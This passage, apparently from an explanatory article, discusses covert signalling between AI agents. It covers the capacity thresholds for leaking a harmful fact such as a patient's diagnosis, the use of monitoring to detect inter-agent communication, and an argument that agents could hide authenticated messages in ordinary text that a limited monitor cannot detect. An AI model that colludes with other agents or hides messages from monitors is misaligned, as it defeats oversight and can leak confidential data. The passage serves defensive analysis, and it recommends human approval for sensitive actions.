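- the sender isn't strategic;
- the agents don't share enough knowledge to settle on a harmful fact;
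- the remaining capacity is smaller than the uncertainty about the most harmful fact.

The third condition can be stricter than a limit of one bit. If 1% of patients have a certain diagnosis, the uncertainty about each patient is H(0.01), or about 0.08 bit, because the answer is nearly always no. A single reading of 0.92 bit far exceeds that. Readings of 0.001 bit each would add up to 0.08 bit after about 80, although a receiver would need thousands to get a reliable answer about one particular patient.

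Reducing capacity still helps because the agents then need more readings to communicate. Thousands of readings take time, cost money and leave a pattern in the server's logs, whereas one strong reading may look like ordinary use. The Orange Book's audits are meant to detect such activity, and OpenAI has added checks for communication between agents to its monitoring, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*. To prevent harm, monitoring must detect the signal before the receiver acts on it.

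Schroeder de Witt is pessimistic about monitoring because capable agents may be able to hide messages in ordinary text so well that a monitor with limited computing power can't detect them. If the agents can also authenticate their messages, an investigator can't test them by posing as a partner. This argument is theoretical, and some of the evidence for its assumptions is preliminary. It applies most strongly to agents that are allowed to exchange text, because removing that channel would also remove their useful communication. Agents that don't need to communicate can run on separate engines, and an operator can turn off many of the server channels without changing what the agents can do.

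Where some communication has to remain, Schroeder de Witt recommends designing the system to limit the harm a successful signal could cause. For example, an operator could require a person to approve a payment or the release of a confidential file, so that a one-bit signal from another agent could not trigger either one alone.
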